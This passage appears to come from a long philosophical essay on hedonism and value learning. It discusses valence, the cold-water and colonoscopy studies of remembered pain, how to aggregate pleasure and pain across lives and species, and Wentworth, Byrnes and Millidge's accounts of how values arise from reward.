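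These cases show that the tester shouldn't simply count painful sensations. If the sensation itself made pain bad, a patient who calmly described his pain after taking morphine would be nearly as badly off as before. A felt-quality theorist can say that he still has the sensation but has lost a separate feeling of unpleasantness, while an attitudinal theorist can say that he has stopped disliking the sensation, and both descriptions fit what he tells the doctor.

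Some people with asymbolia also fail to react to threatening gestures, so they may have lost a general concern for their bodies, not just one ingredient of pain. If so, pain may normally be bad for people partly because they care about their bodies. This would be a difficulty for the proposal, which counts caring about one's body among the values that pain explains. A hedonist could answer that this concern only causes the unpleasant feeling, and that the feeling is what matters once it occurs.

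The difference between wanting and liking may matter less for pain than for pleasure. Some researchers argue that the unpleasantness of physical pain can't be separated from the urge to make it stop. But a definition based on bodily pain would leave out grief and other emotional pain. People with certain mutations in the gene SCN9A apparently still feel these, even though they don't feel pain from burns or broken bones.

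### Whether neuroscience has a definition

Researchers use the word "valence" for how positive or negative a state is. Sceptics say that affective neuroscience, the study of emotion and feeling in the brain, has no agreed definition of valence and isn't moving towards one. Different researchers have described it as the brain's way of encoding value, as a label for what deserves attention, and as a response to things going better or worse than expected, but the sceptics point to exceptions to each description.

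They also find the anatomy puzzling. It is easy to cause pain through the nerves that detect injury, but hard to find a place in the brain responsible for it. Pleasure has no such nerves, but researchers have found "hedonic hotspots", small regions where certain drugs increase liking. Nobody knows what makes one region a hotspot when its neighbours aren't.

Tye was more hopeful, and thought in *Neural Circuit Motifs in Valence Processing* (2018) that the concept of valence was beginning to find a grounding in neuroscience. Researchers share some methods. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) maps another hotspot by counting tongue movements and paw licks, much as Berridge and Robinson did in 1998. Robinson and Berridge also say that most affective neuroscientists no longer think dopamine causes pleasure, though they quote prominent addiction researchers who still write as if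 it did.

The basic disagreement remains, however. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls thinks that genes specify certain rewards as goals, and that the same specification makes an animal work for a reward and produces an emotion when it gets one. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) explains that this would be simpler, because evolution wouldn't need to specify wanting and liking separately. That is a good reason to expect wanting and liking to occur together in a healthy animal, but a drug or an injury could still separate them.

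Williams distinguishes felt valence from functional valence. A state has felt valence if it is pleasant or unpleasant to be in. It has functional valence if it has the same kinds of causes and effects as pleasant or unpleasant states, whether or not anyone feels it. He adds that people still dispute what these causes and effects are, even in humans. So the sceptics seem right that there is no agreed definition, but the experiments have ruled out some bad ones.

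### Measuring hedonic tone

Only felt valence has the certainty that Müller was looking for, but scientists can observe only functional valence in other people and animals. Berridge and Aldridge distinguish four kinds of utility, which makes it clearer what each measure captures. Predicted utility is how good someone expects a thing to be, and decision utility is how strongly they choose it. Experienced utility is how good it is at the time, and remembered utility is how good they later recall it being. Hedonic tone corresponds to experienced utility, so it is better to ask someone about a milkshake while they are drinking it than before or afterwards.

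Even then, a person who rates a milkshake at seven out of ten might be describing a feeling or an attitude, and may not know which. Facial reactions don't depend on words, but an animal might make them without feeling anything. A sensible tester would use several measures and be most confident when the measures agree. When they disagree, as they did for the cocaine users, the tester needs a theory about which to trust.

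Hedonic tone therefore has the best claim to be irrefutable, but only for someone's own present experience, and only if illusionism is false. The table compares it with the other candidates but omits motivational valence, the brain's running assessment of whether a thought or plan is worth pursuing, which matters more for explaining how people acquire particular values.

| Signal | What it measures | Could a better world model refute it? |
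|---|---|---|
| Felt hedonic tone | How pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels now | Probably not for one's own present experience, unless illusionism is true |
| Liking or disliking an experience | The person's attitude to what they are feeling | The attitude is real while it lasts, but it may depend on a false belief |
| Facial and bodily reactions | The brain's evaluation of a taste, felt or not | Yes, as evidence of feeling |
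| Painful sensation | Where and how strongly something hurts | Probably not, but the person may not mind it |
| Wanting | The pull towards a thing | Yes, as evidence of pleasure, since people can want what they don't enjoy |
| Reward prediction error | How far a reward differs from what the learner expected | Yes, because better information changes the expectation |
| Functional valence | Whether a state has the usual causes and effects of a pleasant or unpleasant one | Yes, as evidence of feeling |

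## Adding up pleasure and pain over a life and across minds

After deciding which states count as pleasure or pain, a tester still has to combine them. For example, someone with a toothache may have to choose between an hour of sharp pain at the dentist and months of a dull ache, and they can't tell which is worse overall by comparing single moments of each. The simplest method is to add up the feelings.

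### The lifetime total

The LessWrong post *Volition* does this for a whole life. A reasonable reconstruction of its formula is

W = ∫ [P(t) − S(t)] dt, from birth to expected death,

where P(t) is how much pleasure the agent feels at time t and S(t) is how much pain. The agent's volition is the way of acting that makes W as large as possible. The post offers this as a step towards formalising coherent extrapolated volition, and claims that nobody needs to assume any further ultimate value to explain what people do.

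The agent can't change past pleasure and pain, so only the remaining years affect its choices. But the formula has to let the date of death depend on what the agent chooses. A smoker's decision about whether to quit affects how many years the integral covers, and a formula with a fixed date of death would leave out any years gained.

Delayed gratification is the easiest to answer of the apparent counterexamples the post considers. A student who gives up her weekends to become a vet loses some pleasure now, but she may gain more over the next forty years, so her choice could well raise her lifetime total.

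Sacrifice is harder to explain. According to the post, social and moral thinking can produce internal rewards large enough to outweigh what the person gives up. This may be true of a man who gives his sister a kidney and is proud of it for years. But a soldier who throws himself on a grenade has perhaps a second to enjoy having done so. If he would otherwise have lived happily for another forty years, he gives up more than a billion seconds, so that second would have to be over a billion times as pleasant as an average second of the life he lost. A defender could say that guilt would have made those forty years miserable. That is possible, but if the only evidence for the guilt is that he jumped, the theory would fit whatever he did, because if he had stayed where he was, the defender could have said that he expected to feel little guilt.

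The post first explains addiction by saying that the addict's reward circuit treats the drug as a net gain. It also says that the total defines what the addict ideally wants, while actual behaviour only approximates this and has many "bugs". If choices that raise the total support the theory and choices that lower it are bugs, no behaviour could refute the theory. Someone could use the same method to defend the claim that people want only knowledge, by calling everything they do for other reasons a bug. The total might still be a good standard for judging an addict's choices, but its supporters would then have to explain why the addict should accept it.

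People with abulia have lost much of their will to do anything. The post describes this as a disorder of the reward circuit, limits the theory to agents whose circuits work, and adds that natural selection wouldn't preserve circuits that don't. It gives a similar answer to cases in which a drug or operation separates motivation from pleasure. Limiting a theory to healthy agents is fair if there is some way to identify them besides checking whether they fit the theory. Natural selection doesn't provide one, because it favours reproduction rather than pleasure. An urge to risk one's life for one's children could spread even if it lowered parents' lifetime totals. A person with abulia still has a life that can go well or badly, and a method for extrapolating values ought to have something to offer him.

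### A common scale and a zero point

The tester needs numbers for feelings to calculate the total. *SENSORY Welfare Hedonism* gives a similar rule in more detail and measures pleasure in "hedons" and pain in "dolors". The amount of pleasure in an episode is its duration in seconds multiplied by its intensity. The paper gives the unit of intensity only as "???".

Suppose a hiker spends 100 minutes enjoying the scenery at an intensity of 3 and 50 minutes suffering from blisters at an intensity of 5. The pleasure comes to 300 and the pain to 250, so the total is +50. If each unit of pain counts 1.5 times as much as a unit of pleasure, the pain comes to 375 and the total is −75. The walk stops being worthwhile once pain counts more than 1.2 times as much as pleasure.

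The tester might add such a weight because a 5 on the hiker's pain scale is a stronger feeling than a 5 on the pleasure scale. Better measurement could in principle correct this mismatch. But some philosophers think that pain matters more than pleasure even when the two are equally intense. No measurement could settle whether they are right, and it is hard to see how the hiker could learn this by introspection, since neither feeling indicates how much pleasure would make up for a given pain.

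The tester could try to infer a rate from the trades people make, such as accepting painful jobs for money or going through childbirth to have a child. But a mother may want the child rather than the pleasure of having one, in which case we can learn little from her choice about how much pleasure makes up for the pain of labour. To infer the rate from her choice, the tester has to assume that she was trading one feeling for another, which is part of what the theory is supposed to establish.

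Bodily signs don't give us an exchange rate between pleasure and pain either. Brian Tomasik points out in his Reducing Suffering essay *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* that people scream, cry and swear from pleasure as well as from pain, and that both can leave strong memories. These similarities make it more plausible that pleasure and pain belong on one scale, but two equally loud screams may express feelings of very different strengths.

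The total also needs a zero point, at which an experience is neither good nor bad. Suppose a person can have either 80 years at an average level of 2 or 50 years at an average level of 4. The totals are 160 and 200, so the shorter life is better. Now suppose the zero was set too high, and every moment is really 3 units better than it seemed. The totals become 400 and 350, so the longer life is better. If both lives were the same length, the mistake would change their totals equally, so their ranking would stay the same. The zero therefore matters most in decisions about how long to live or whether to create a new life.

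Behaviour may not reveal where the zero point between pleasure and pain is. An animal that feels −5 when hungry and +5 when fed has a reason to look for food, but so does one that feels +1 when hungry and +11 when fed. In Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, Tomasik asks whether engineers could build a mind motivated entirely by "gradients of bliss", so that an injury would only make it less happy. He speculates about why animals feel pain as well as pleasure, but says he remains very confused. If such a mind is possible, an observer couldn't tell from what a creature seeks and avoids whether it ever suffers.

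People can at least describe their experiences. The tester might ask whether they would rather be unconscious for a while than have an experience, and set zero at the point where they have no preference. Even then, someone might want to sleep through a pleasant train journey because they are eager to arrive, so the tester would have to separate their feelings about the journey from their other aims.

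### Experienced and remembered pain

In the formula, a minute of pain counts the same wherever it comes in a life. So adding painful moments to the end of an episode can only make it worse, and adding pleasant ones can only make it better. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, call this principle "temporal monotonicity". They found that people's choices often violate it, even though it sounds hard to deny.

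They asked 32 male students to keep one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the water slowly warmed to about 15 °C. This was still unpleasant, but less so for most of them. The order of the trials varied, and the students recorded their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, average discomfort was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one. In the long trial, it then fell by 2.65 points during the extra 30 seconds.

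The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Although the long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, 22 of the 32 (69%) chose it. In a repeat of the experiment without the continuous ratings, 24 of 37 people also chose it. The preference was stronger among students whose discomfort had clearly fallen at the end. Of the 21 whose ratings dropped by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

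Most of the students knew which trial was longer, but they tended to say that it had caused less discomfort overall. One muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Kahneman and colleagues think that people judge an episode mainly by its worst moment and its last, and that its duration matters much less. For example, a procedure that lasts 60 minutes at a constant −4 has a total of −240. If the doctor adds 20 minutes at −1, the total falls to −260, but the average of the worst and last moments improves from −4 to −2.5. A patient who went by memory would prefer the longer procedure, even though its total is worse.

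Pleasure seems to work similarly. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed people pleasant and unpleasant film clips, such as penguins playing and an amputation. Each clip had a short version and one three times as long. Viewers' later ratings of a clip depended on its best or worst moment and its last moment, and its length didn't independently predict them. Adding up someone's memories of pleasure would therefore undercount long pleasures as well as long pains.

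Kahneman and colleagues also describe a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but their length had no significant effect on how patients judged them afterwards. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tried to improve such memories. They randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal colonoscopy or one in which the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. On a ten-point scale, patients rated their pain in the last few minutes at 1.7 with the added interval and 2.5 without it. Afterwards, they rated their total discomfort at 4.4 with the interval and 4.9 without it.

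The trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people prefer more pain to less, because the modified procedure may not have caused more pain in total. It lasted 27.6 minutes on average, with average pain of 3.5, while the normal procedure lasted 26.8 minutes, with average pain of 3.7. Multiplying duration by average pain gives rough totals of 97 and 99. Patients' memories also matched their average pain more closely than their worst or final pain, but the procedure's length was again only weakly correlated with the pain they remembered (0.10).

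Over the following years, 53% of the patients in the modified group came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for the patients' medical histories and findings, Redelmeier and colleagues estimated that the odds of returning were 41% higher in the modified group, with a confidence interval from 2% to 96%. If a better memory brings people back, it could save some of them from dying of cancer. A hedonist could then recommend the extra minutes for the years of life they add.

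*More pain or less?* (Broome, 1996) considers whether doctors should prolong a patient's pain so that it ends more gently. Kahneman and colleagues point out that few patients would agree to extra pain just for a better memory, but that people who have been through both the shorter and the longer episode generally prefer the longer one. We usually think experience makes people better informed, so it isn't obvious which preference should count.

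Extrapolation gives some reason to favor the total. The students seem to have chosen the long trial because they misjudged how much it had hurt, not because they were willing to suffer for a nicer memory. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that any of them would have kept a hand in the water if offered a towel after 60 seconds. A better-informed student would probably have chosen the short trial. Memories still matter, because remembering can be painful too. In the invented case, the extra 20 minutes add 20 units of pain. If they spare the patient more than 20 units of dread before the next appointment, the longer procedure has the better total.

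Some preferences about when pleasure and pain occur don't depend on a mistake. *Volition* concludes that value is the "shape" of expected pleasure and pain across a life, but a plain total ignores shape. Forty years at a level of 1 and forty at a level of 3 total 160 in either order, yet many people would prefer the life that improves. A hedonist might suspect that they are imagining extra hope in one life and extra regret in the other, when the numbers already include those feelings. But someone who understood this could still want their life to improve, and the total would not reflect that preference.

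### Comparing one person's feelings with another's

The lifetime total in *Volition* covers only one agent. Other people's pain affects the total only if it changes how the agent feels. Müller would add up everyone's feelings because he thinks personal identity is an illusion. Even if he is right about identity, adding up everyone's feelings creates another problem of scale, because the tester must compare the strength of feelings in different people.

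In the colonoscopy trial, women reported average pain of 4.0 and men 3.3. The women may have been in more pain, or they may have given higher ratings to the same amount of pain. The scale ran from "no pain" to "extreme pain", but what a patient considers extreme may depend on their past experience. Observers may not judge pain much better. In the earlier colonoscopy study, doctors and nurses judged the patients' discomfort without seeing the ratings, and their judgements too depended on the worst and final moments and not on the length of the procedure.

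Suppose a nurse has one dose of a painkiller, which would reduce Ann's pain from 6 to 2 or Ben's from 5 to 2. If their units are equal, the dose does more good for Ann, whose pain would fall by 4 rather than 3. But if one of Ben's units represents 1.5 times as much pain as one of Ann's, his reduction of 3 equals 4.5 of her units, and he should get the dose. We couldn't learn this from Ben's own choices, because multiplying all his ratings by 1.5 leaves his preferences in the same order.

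One solution is to score everyone's feelings on the same range, say from −10 for the worst feeling they can have to +10 for the best. This might be a fair way to share influence, but it measures feelings poorly if people differ in how strongly they can feel. Someone whose feelings are all mild would get −10 for a discomfort that other people would hardly notice. Sinhababu's argument that exactly similar pleasures must be equally good doesn't help, because the tester still needs to know when two people's pleasures are similar.

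Similar brains and reactions are some evidence of similar feelings. Nobody needs a precise scale of pain to decide to help someone with a kidney stone before someone with a stubbed toe. Comparing feelings becomes seriously difficult when the differences in feeling are small, or when the people or creatures are very unlike each other.

Without hedonism, a machine would still have to compare the strength of different people's wishes, because coherent extrapolated volition gives more weight to stronger preferences.

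### Suffering that nothing can offset

Adding up pleasure and pain also assumes that enough pleasure can make up for any amount of pain. A podcast host named Aaron disputes this in a debate with the AI researcher Daniel Filan. He accepts that total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, lets us rank any two outcomes. But he denies that every feeling must therefore have a finite value, such as −2 for a paper cut and −2 billion for a week of torture.

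It is mathematically possible to rank outcomes by how much extreme suffering they contain and consider everything else only to break ties. Such a rule ranks every pair of outcomes, but no amount of pleasure can compensate for any increase in extreme suffering. If extreme suffering and pleasure both vary continuously, we can't represent the ranking by giving each outcome a real number.

To decide whether any suffering is like this, Aaron asks what a perfectly rational being would accept for itself. He imagines a genie who offers him any pleasure for as long as he likes, if he also lives the life of every factory-farmed animal. He would refuse, and thinks he would still refuse if he were much more rational. He traces this intuition partly to being very hungry for five days on a backpacking trip. He made a point of remembering how bad it was, because he knew he wouldn't be able to appreciate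 it later.

Filan answered that even if people forget how bad some pains are, it doesn't follow that nothing could make up for them, and Aaron agreed. Filan also thought the genie's offer was a poor test, because in real life terrible suffering can permanently change a person and spoil the pleasure that comes afterwards. He preferred to consider a gamble with a small chance of terrible suffering and a large chance of great pleasure, which he thought would always be worthwhile if the chance of suffering were small enough. People take such risks whenever they go to the beach, where there might be a shark.

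Aaron would reject a 1% chance of living one of the worst factory-farmed lives. He was undecided at one in a million and inclined to accept at one in 100 trillion. But he suspected he was treating the tiny chance as zero, and put more trust in his intuition about a world where one person suffers and 100 trillion are happy. Filan thought people are more likely to be rational about risks, because they have more practice with them. Aaron's view also seems to imply that a person who couldn't help anyone else would have no good reason to go on living, since being alive always carries some risk of agony. He didn't accept that conclusion, and counted it against his argument.

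A version of Aaron's view can avoid this difficulty. Suppose that no amount of happiness can be worth more than 100 in total, and that a certain torture is worth −200. Then no amount of happiness can make up for the torture. But a gamble between happiness worth nearly 100 and the torture is worth taking if the chance of torture is less than about a third, since 100 × 2/3 equals 200 × 1/3. So a person could reasonably go to the beach.

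This version has an awkward consequence for groups. If 100 trillion people each accept a one-in-100-trillion chance of being tortured, we should expect about one of them to be tortured. Each person's gamble looks good on its own, but the likely result for the group is no better than −100. The view also no longer simply adds up pleasure and pain, because a pleasure is worth less when there is already a lot of happiness.

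Aaron's claim concerns causing suffering that wouldn't otherwise exist, so it doesn't forbid a painful operation that prevents worse pain. But it could greatly change a machine's plans. If enough pleasure can offset any suffering, filling other planets with life might be good even though some of the creatures would live in agony. Aaron would probably refuse to do this if wild animals were included, and he was more than 70% sure that human enjoyment of meat couldn't offset the suffering in factory farms.

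### Whether to count only human feelings

Coherent extrapolated volition starts only from human wishes, so animals matter only as far as people would care about them after extrapolation. In *CEV*, Tomasik calls the choice of minds "totally arbitrary" and asks why it should leave out animals, dead people, people who might have been born, or even imaginary creatures that care only about making paperclips. Whoever chooses which minds to include has already put their own values into the process.

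Some people want to preserve wild nature or spread life through the universe no matter how much animals suffer, and Tomasik doesn't want those wishes to influence the outcome. Learning more might change some people's minds, but he doubts it would change everyone's, since people who have thought carefully about abortion still disagree. He later became more sympathetic to the spirit of coherent extrapolated volition, because cooperating means accepting that you won't get everything you want.

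One commenter replied that leaving some parts of a procedure unspecified doesn't make its result completely arbitrary. Excluding people with objectionable values would also encourage groups to race to build the machine first, making serious mistakes more likely. Another commenter expected extrapolation to help animals, because people are kinder to animals when they can see them suffer. He thought it significant that LessWrong readers were more often vegetarian than the general public. Someone answered that the readers' rate of 12.4% was probably typical of elite universities.

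Another commenter warned that Tomasik cares much more about suffering than about happiness. Someone who weighs the two differently might accept his facts about wild animals and still reject his conclusions. The weight in the hiker's calculation would likewise affect the conclusion, but on a far larger scale.

Hedonists have less excuse for counting only human pleasure and pain. If pain is bad because of how it feels, an equally intense pain in a pig is equally bad, because being human isn't part of the feeling. A hedonist could give other reasons for favouring humans, such as our ability to make agreements with one another, but those reasons don't come from pleasure or pain. Requiring the ability to make agreements would also exclude babies.

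In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, the independent researcher Moret proposes extrapolating the wishes of all sentient beings, including animals and any future digital minds that can feel. He compares extrapolating only human wishes to extrapolating only those of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. The men or the executive might turn out to care about everyone else, but nobody left out should have to rely on that. Animals have even less reason to rely on our concern, given how we treat them on factory farms for the sake of taste.

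The machine would build a model of each creature's mind and improve the model's knowledge and reasoning, without changing the creature itself. Moret accepts that nobody knows what a squirrel would want after such improvements, but he thinks every sentient being at least wants to have good experiences and avoid bad ones. He would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient.

Moret would have the machine act on the wishes of those who exist at each moment, adding new beings when they come into existence. If the machine instead tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after its action, it could create huge numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes and satisfy those. A commenter on Tomasik's post raised a similar worry about a person who copies himself until his copies outnumber everyone else. Under Moret's rule, existing beings could see the danger and refuse to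 create such minds. A weakness is that creatures that begin their lives in agony would get a say only after the agony had started, although Moret expects the machine to stop it once it knew their wishes.

According to Moret, Yudkowsky has given several reasons for extrapolating only the wishes of humans. If people would care about animals after enough reflection, their extrapolated wishes will already protect animals. Animals' own extrapolated wishes may also be so strange that we would hate the results. And designers who include animals would be siding with people who care about them, which would be unfair to people who don't. Moret answers that predators might want to hunt, but their victims' wish to avoid suffering would be stronger. On fairness, Moret replies that the human-only version includes young children, who have no more say in the design than animals do.

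Moret is less confident that anyone should try to carry out his proposal. A machine that valued digital minds might create vast numbers of them and fail to notice that they were suffering. People who wanted a human-only version might also react so strongly against his proposal that animals ended up worse off.

A hedonic total would need less speculation about a squirrel's wishes, because it would count what the squirrel feels now. But it would make comparing minds much harder. Suppose 1,000 people each get 1 unit of pleasure a day from eating eggs, and the 5,000 hens that lay them each suffer 2 units a day on a hen's scale. If one hen unit equals w human units, the daily total is 1,000 − 10,000w, so the eggs are worth it only if w is below 0.1. People can't work out w by examining their own feelings, and the hens can't report theirs.

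## Inferring a person's values from what their brain rewards

A hedonic total counts every pleasure as a quantity of value. If a man enjoys seeing a colleague humiliated, his enjoyment is added to the total even if he is ashamed of it an hour later. Another approach treats pleasure and pain as evidence of what a person values. Enjoying an evening with friends then gives someone a reason to believe that they value friendship. This evidence can be misleading, but a person who knows why can discount it.

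### Rewards as evidence

Wentworth and his co-author David Lorell developed this approach to solve a puzzle. People often talk as if they could be wrong about their own values. Someone may say they thought they wanted a promotion but found it disappointing, or that they spent years on a career that was really their parents' idea of success. They mean that they had a false belief about themselves, not just that one urge has replaced another. Beliefs need evidence, but facts about how the world is don't seem to settle how it ought to be.

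Wentworth and Lorell's solution, summarised in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, is that the brain treats reward signals as evidence about the person's values. Unlike a simple reinforcement learner, a person has something like a map of their own values. A reward changes the map, and anything else the person knows can change it too.

Their example is escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. A diner tries it without knowing what it is, enjoys it and concludes that it is good. Then someone tells her what she is eating. She pictures squirming larvae, feels disgusted and thinks less of the dish. Next she hears that escamoles are very healthy. Because she already values health, this raises her opinion of the dish without giving her any pleasure. Finally, she realizes that she would feel disgusted by almost any insect in her mouth. Her disgust is therefore weak evidence about whether she values this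 dish, and she partly reverses the drop in her opinion that it caused.

Some invented numbers show how the last step works. Suppose the diner is 50% sure that she values the dish, and then the disgust gives her a low reward. At first she thinks that a low reward has a probability of 0.1 if she values the dish and 0.8 if she doesn't. Her new belief should be

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.05 / 0.45 ≈ 11%.

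Then she remembers that people have an inborn aversion to putting insects in their mouths. This makes a low reward likely either way, with a probability of 0.9 if she values the dish and 0.95 if she doesn't. The calculation becomes

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.45 / 0.925 ≈ 49%.

The aversion explains the disgust so well that the disgust is almost no evidence about her values. If she were only 70% sure that she had this aversion, she would average the cases with and without it, weighted by their probabilities. A low reward would then have a probability of 0.66 if she values the dish and 0.905 if she doesn't, and her belief that she values it would fall to 42%.

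Wentworth and Lorell think people choose by averaging over this kind of uncertainty. Suppose a plate of escamoles costs the diner 1, and is worth 4 to her if she values the dish and nothing if she doesn't. If there is a 49% chance that she values it, the plate is worth nearly 2 on average, so she should order it. If the chance is 11%, it is worth about 0.4, so she shouldn't.

The approach also gives a learner one less reason to wirehead, or tamper with its own reward signal. A diner who took a pill that made everything delicious would know that the pill had caused her pleasure, so the pleasure would not show that she valued the food. Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt had already proposed an idealised version of the method for machines, mainly to prevent wireheading.

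The diner can use reward to get from "is" to "ought" only because she already believes that people tend to find what they value rewarding. The 0.1 and the 0.8 express that belief, and she couldn't have learned it from rewards alone. She also learns only whether she values the dish, not whether anyone should eat it, so Carlsmith's nihilist could accept the whole calculation. This limit matters less for extrapolated volition, which aims to discover what a person would want.

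A different objection is that rewards create values rather than reveal them. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises work by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who give the example of a friend's smile activating someone's reward centre. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, and these thoughts come to influence later decisions in similar situations. Pope and Turner call such influences "shards" and think that human values consist of them. If they are right, the person may not have valued the friendship before the rewards began, in which case the first reward could not have revealed that value.

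### Whether there is anything to learn about

Wentworth and Lorell reply that values are real in the way that Harry Potter is. Readers can learn about him, predict what he will do and make mistakes about him, even though he doesn't exist. Wentworth and Lorell also imagine a television showing a strange object that exists only as computer-generated images. A viewer can recognise the object when it reappears, expect a shiny spot to stay where it was and notice a scratch for the first time. The object counts as "a thing" because the images are much easier to predict and describe if we suppose they all show the same object. In the same way, a person has values to the extent that we can describe their rewards more briefly by supposing that one consistent set of values produced them.

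Wentworth and Lorell accept that this could turn out to be false. Suppose someone's brain has responded to 100 events, each time with either pleasure or displeasure. Listing the responses takes 100 bits. Suppose the rule "she likes company and dislikes noise" takes 20 bits to write and gets 90 responses right. Identifying the ten exceptions takes about 44 more bits, so the full description takes about 64. If the rule got only 60 responses right, identifying the exceptions would take about 93 bits, and the total of 113 would be longer than the list. If no other rule gave a description shorter than the list, she would have no values in this sense.

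The same method can distinguish a change in someone's values from a change in their beliefs about those values. Suppose the woman had a child halfway through the 100 events. A single 20-bit rule for the whole period has 30 exceptions and takes about 105 bits, including the exceptions. Two 20-bit rules, one for before the birth and one for after, have five exceptions each and take about 82 bits in total. The shorter description contains two sets of values, so her values changed. Now suppose someone believes they would do anything for power, then finds that they are too squeamish to hurt people for it. If they would have felt squeamish all along, one set of values fits the whole period, and only their belief has changed.

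The rats that avoided a salty lever and later approached it may have changed their values, or they may have valued a healthy balance of salt throughout. Wentworth and Lorell's test favours whichever description is shorter. But the length of a description depends on the concepts available for writing it. "She likes company" takes a few bits for someone who has the concept of company, but an enormous number for someone who can refer only to particles. The tester therefore needs a world model to infer a person's values from their rewards, and might infer different values with a better model.

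### From innate drives to learned values

To infer particular values from rewards, the tester also needs to know how the brain connects them. Sotala begins with the value function, the brain's estimate of future reward. Suppose a child gets biscuits worth 10 in her grandmother's kitchen, and her estimate shrinks by a tenth for each step away from them. The hall outside is worth 9, and the garden path is worth 8.1. Since several situations lead to biscuits, it is useful for her brain to group them under a concept such as "visiting Grandma". Sotala defines human values as concepts like this, which cover situations that have brought rewards and which people come to value for their own sake. If the child still wants to visit after her grandmother stops baking, she values the visits for themselves and not only as a means to biscuits.

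Sotala suggests that the brain encodes these estimates partly as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that accompanies a thought. The feeling can spread from one concept to another. Someone afraid of snakes may begin by avoiding zoos, then become anxious about any occasion where a friend might suggest going to one. As evidence that concepts are linked to rewards, he cites a program that DeepMind trained to play Atari games. When it played Space Invaders, it represented screens with similar expected rewards in similar ways, even if they looked different. This shows that a reward learner can develop concepts organised by expected reward, but it is weak evidence that human values are such concepts.

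Knowing why someone values a thing helps the tester extend that value to new situations. American law used to give landowners everything above their land, to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress and the Supreme Court decided that landowners couldn't forbid flights. Sotala points out that a tester with only a record of people's preferences would conclude that ownership should extend upwards without limit. To see that the new rule took away little that landowners cared about, the tester would need to know why they had wanted to own the air.

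In *Valence & Normativity*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a mechanism that could produce such values. One part of the brain generates thoughts, and another gives each thought a number, its motivational valence. If the number is positive, the thought stays in mind and the person tends to act on it; if it's negative, the brain replaces the thought with another. Motivational valence differs from hedonic tone. For example, the thought of going to the dentist can have positive valence even though the drilling will hurt.

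In Byrnes's account, a thought can get its valence in two ways. An innate drive may supply it directly, as when a hungry person starts to eat. Otherwise, the brain estimates it from the valence of similar thoughts and of whatever usually follows. For example, opening a social media site becomes attractive if it often leads to a notification that someone liked a post. Goals are distinct from innate drives. The goal of reducing suffering consists of learned concepts, but Byrnes thinks its motivational force ultimately comes from innate drives, probably social ones such as compassion. In his view, a hunger striker's wish for freedom comes from innate drives just as much as the wish to eat does.

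As a simple approximation, Byrnes treats the valence of a thought as a weighted average of the valences of its parts, with more weight on whatever the person is attending to. Suppose the taste of a cigarette has a valence of +5 for a smoker, and the idea of himself as a smoker has a valence of −10. If 80% of his attention is on the taste and the rest is on that idea, the valence of the thought of smoking is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = +2, and he lights up. If only 30% is on the taste, it is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 10 = −5.5, and he doesn't. Measuring either total would reveal how he was thinking at that moment, but not whether he values smoking.

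Byrnes prefers to use "values" for what people say when asked about their values. He expects the answers to be flattering. Saying "I care about my family" is an action, and its valence depends mostly on how it will make the speaker look to others and to themselves. A person can therefore sincerely say they value being a good friend and often be a bad one. What people say they value is further evidence about their values, but it has its own sources of error.

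### Values learned from culture

In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Beren Millidge gives innate drives a smaller role. He thinks strong rewards for food, water and shelter leave the brain little to optimise once a person reliably has all three. People in rich countries then act largely on ideas about what they should do, which they learn from their culture, mostly through language. He sees values as mainly linguistic concepts, only loosely connected to innate drives. For example, parents and friends talk about honesty until a child can predict which acts they will call honest. A second system, which Millidge calls a reward model, then learns to attach reward to that concept. The brain can also generate rewards from its own concepts and train itself on them, so someone may come to feel rewarded by the thought of having been honest.

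The reward model gives similar concepts similar values, and Millidge says valence can therefore "bleed" between them. Suppose a woman loves national parks, and the politicians who defend the parks also keep defending a tax. Her brain starts to represent parks and the tax as related, so the thought of the tax becomes pleasant too, although approving of one doesn't commit her to the other. Propaganda can exploit this through repetition. Millidge doesn't think the process is simply irrational, because nobody has time to evaluate every idea separately. But it means that her pleasant feeling about the tax may be evidence only of what she has heard.

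Culture may also determine which activities people find rewarding. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's essay imagined a child whose friends admire dutiful work and who learns to feel good about doing it. If the child's parents had encouraged puzzles instead, the child might have learned to enjoy intellectual challenges. Both sets of rewards could be consistent enough to count as real values by Wentworth and Lorell's test, but neither would show what the child valued before learning them.

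Byrnes objected that Millidge makes primary rewards sound too rare. A person who is warm and well fed still wants to impress their friends, and Byrnes thinks this is as much an innate drive as hunger. Millidge agreed that status brings primary rewards, but said that people earn it by living up to whatever their society values, so the same drive can lead to very different behaviour. He also clarified that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in general, not just words. After these concessions, the two accounts differ mainly in how much they attribute to the drives versus the concepts.

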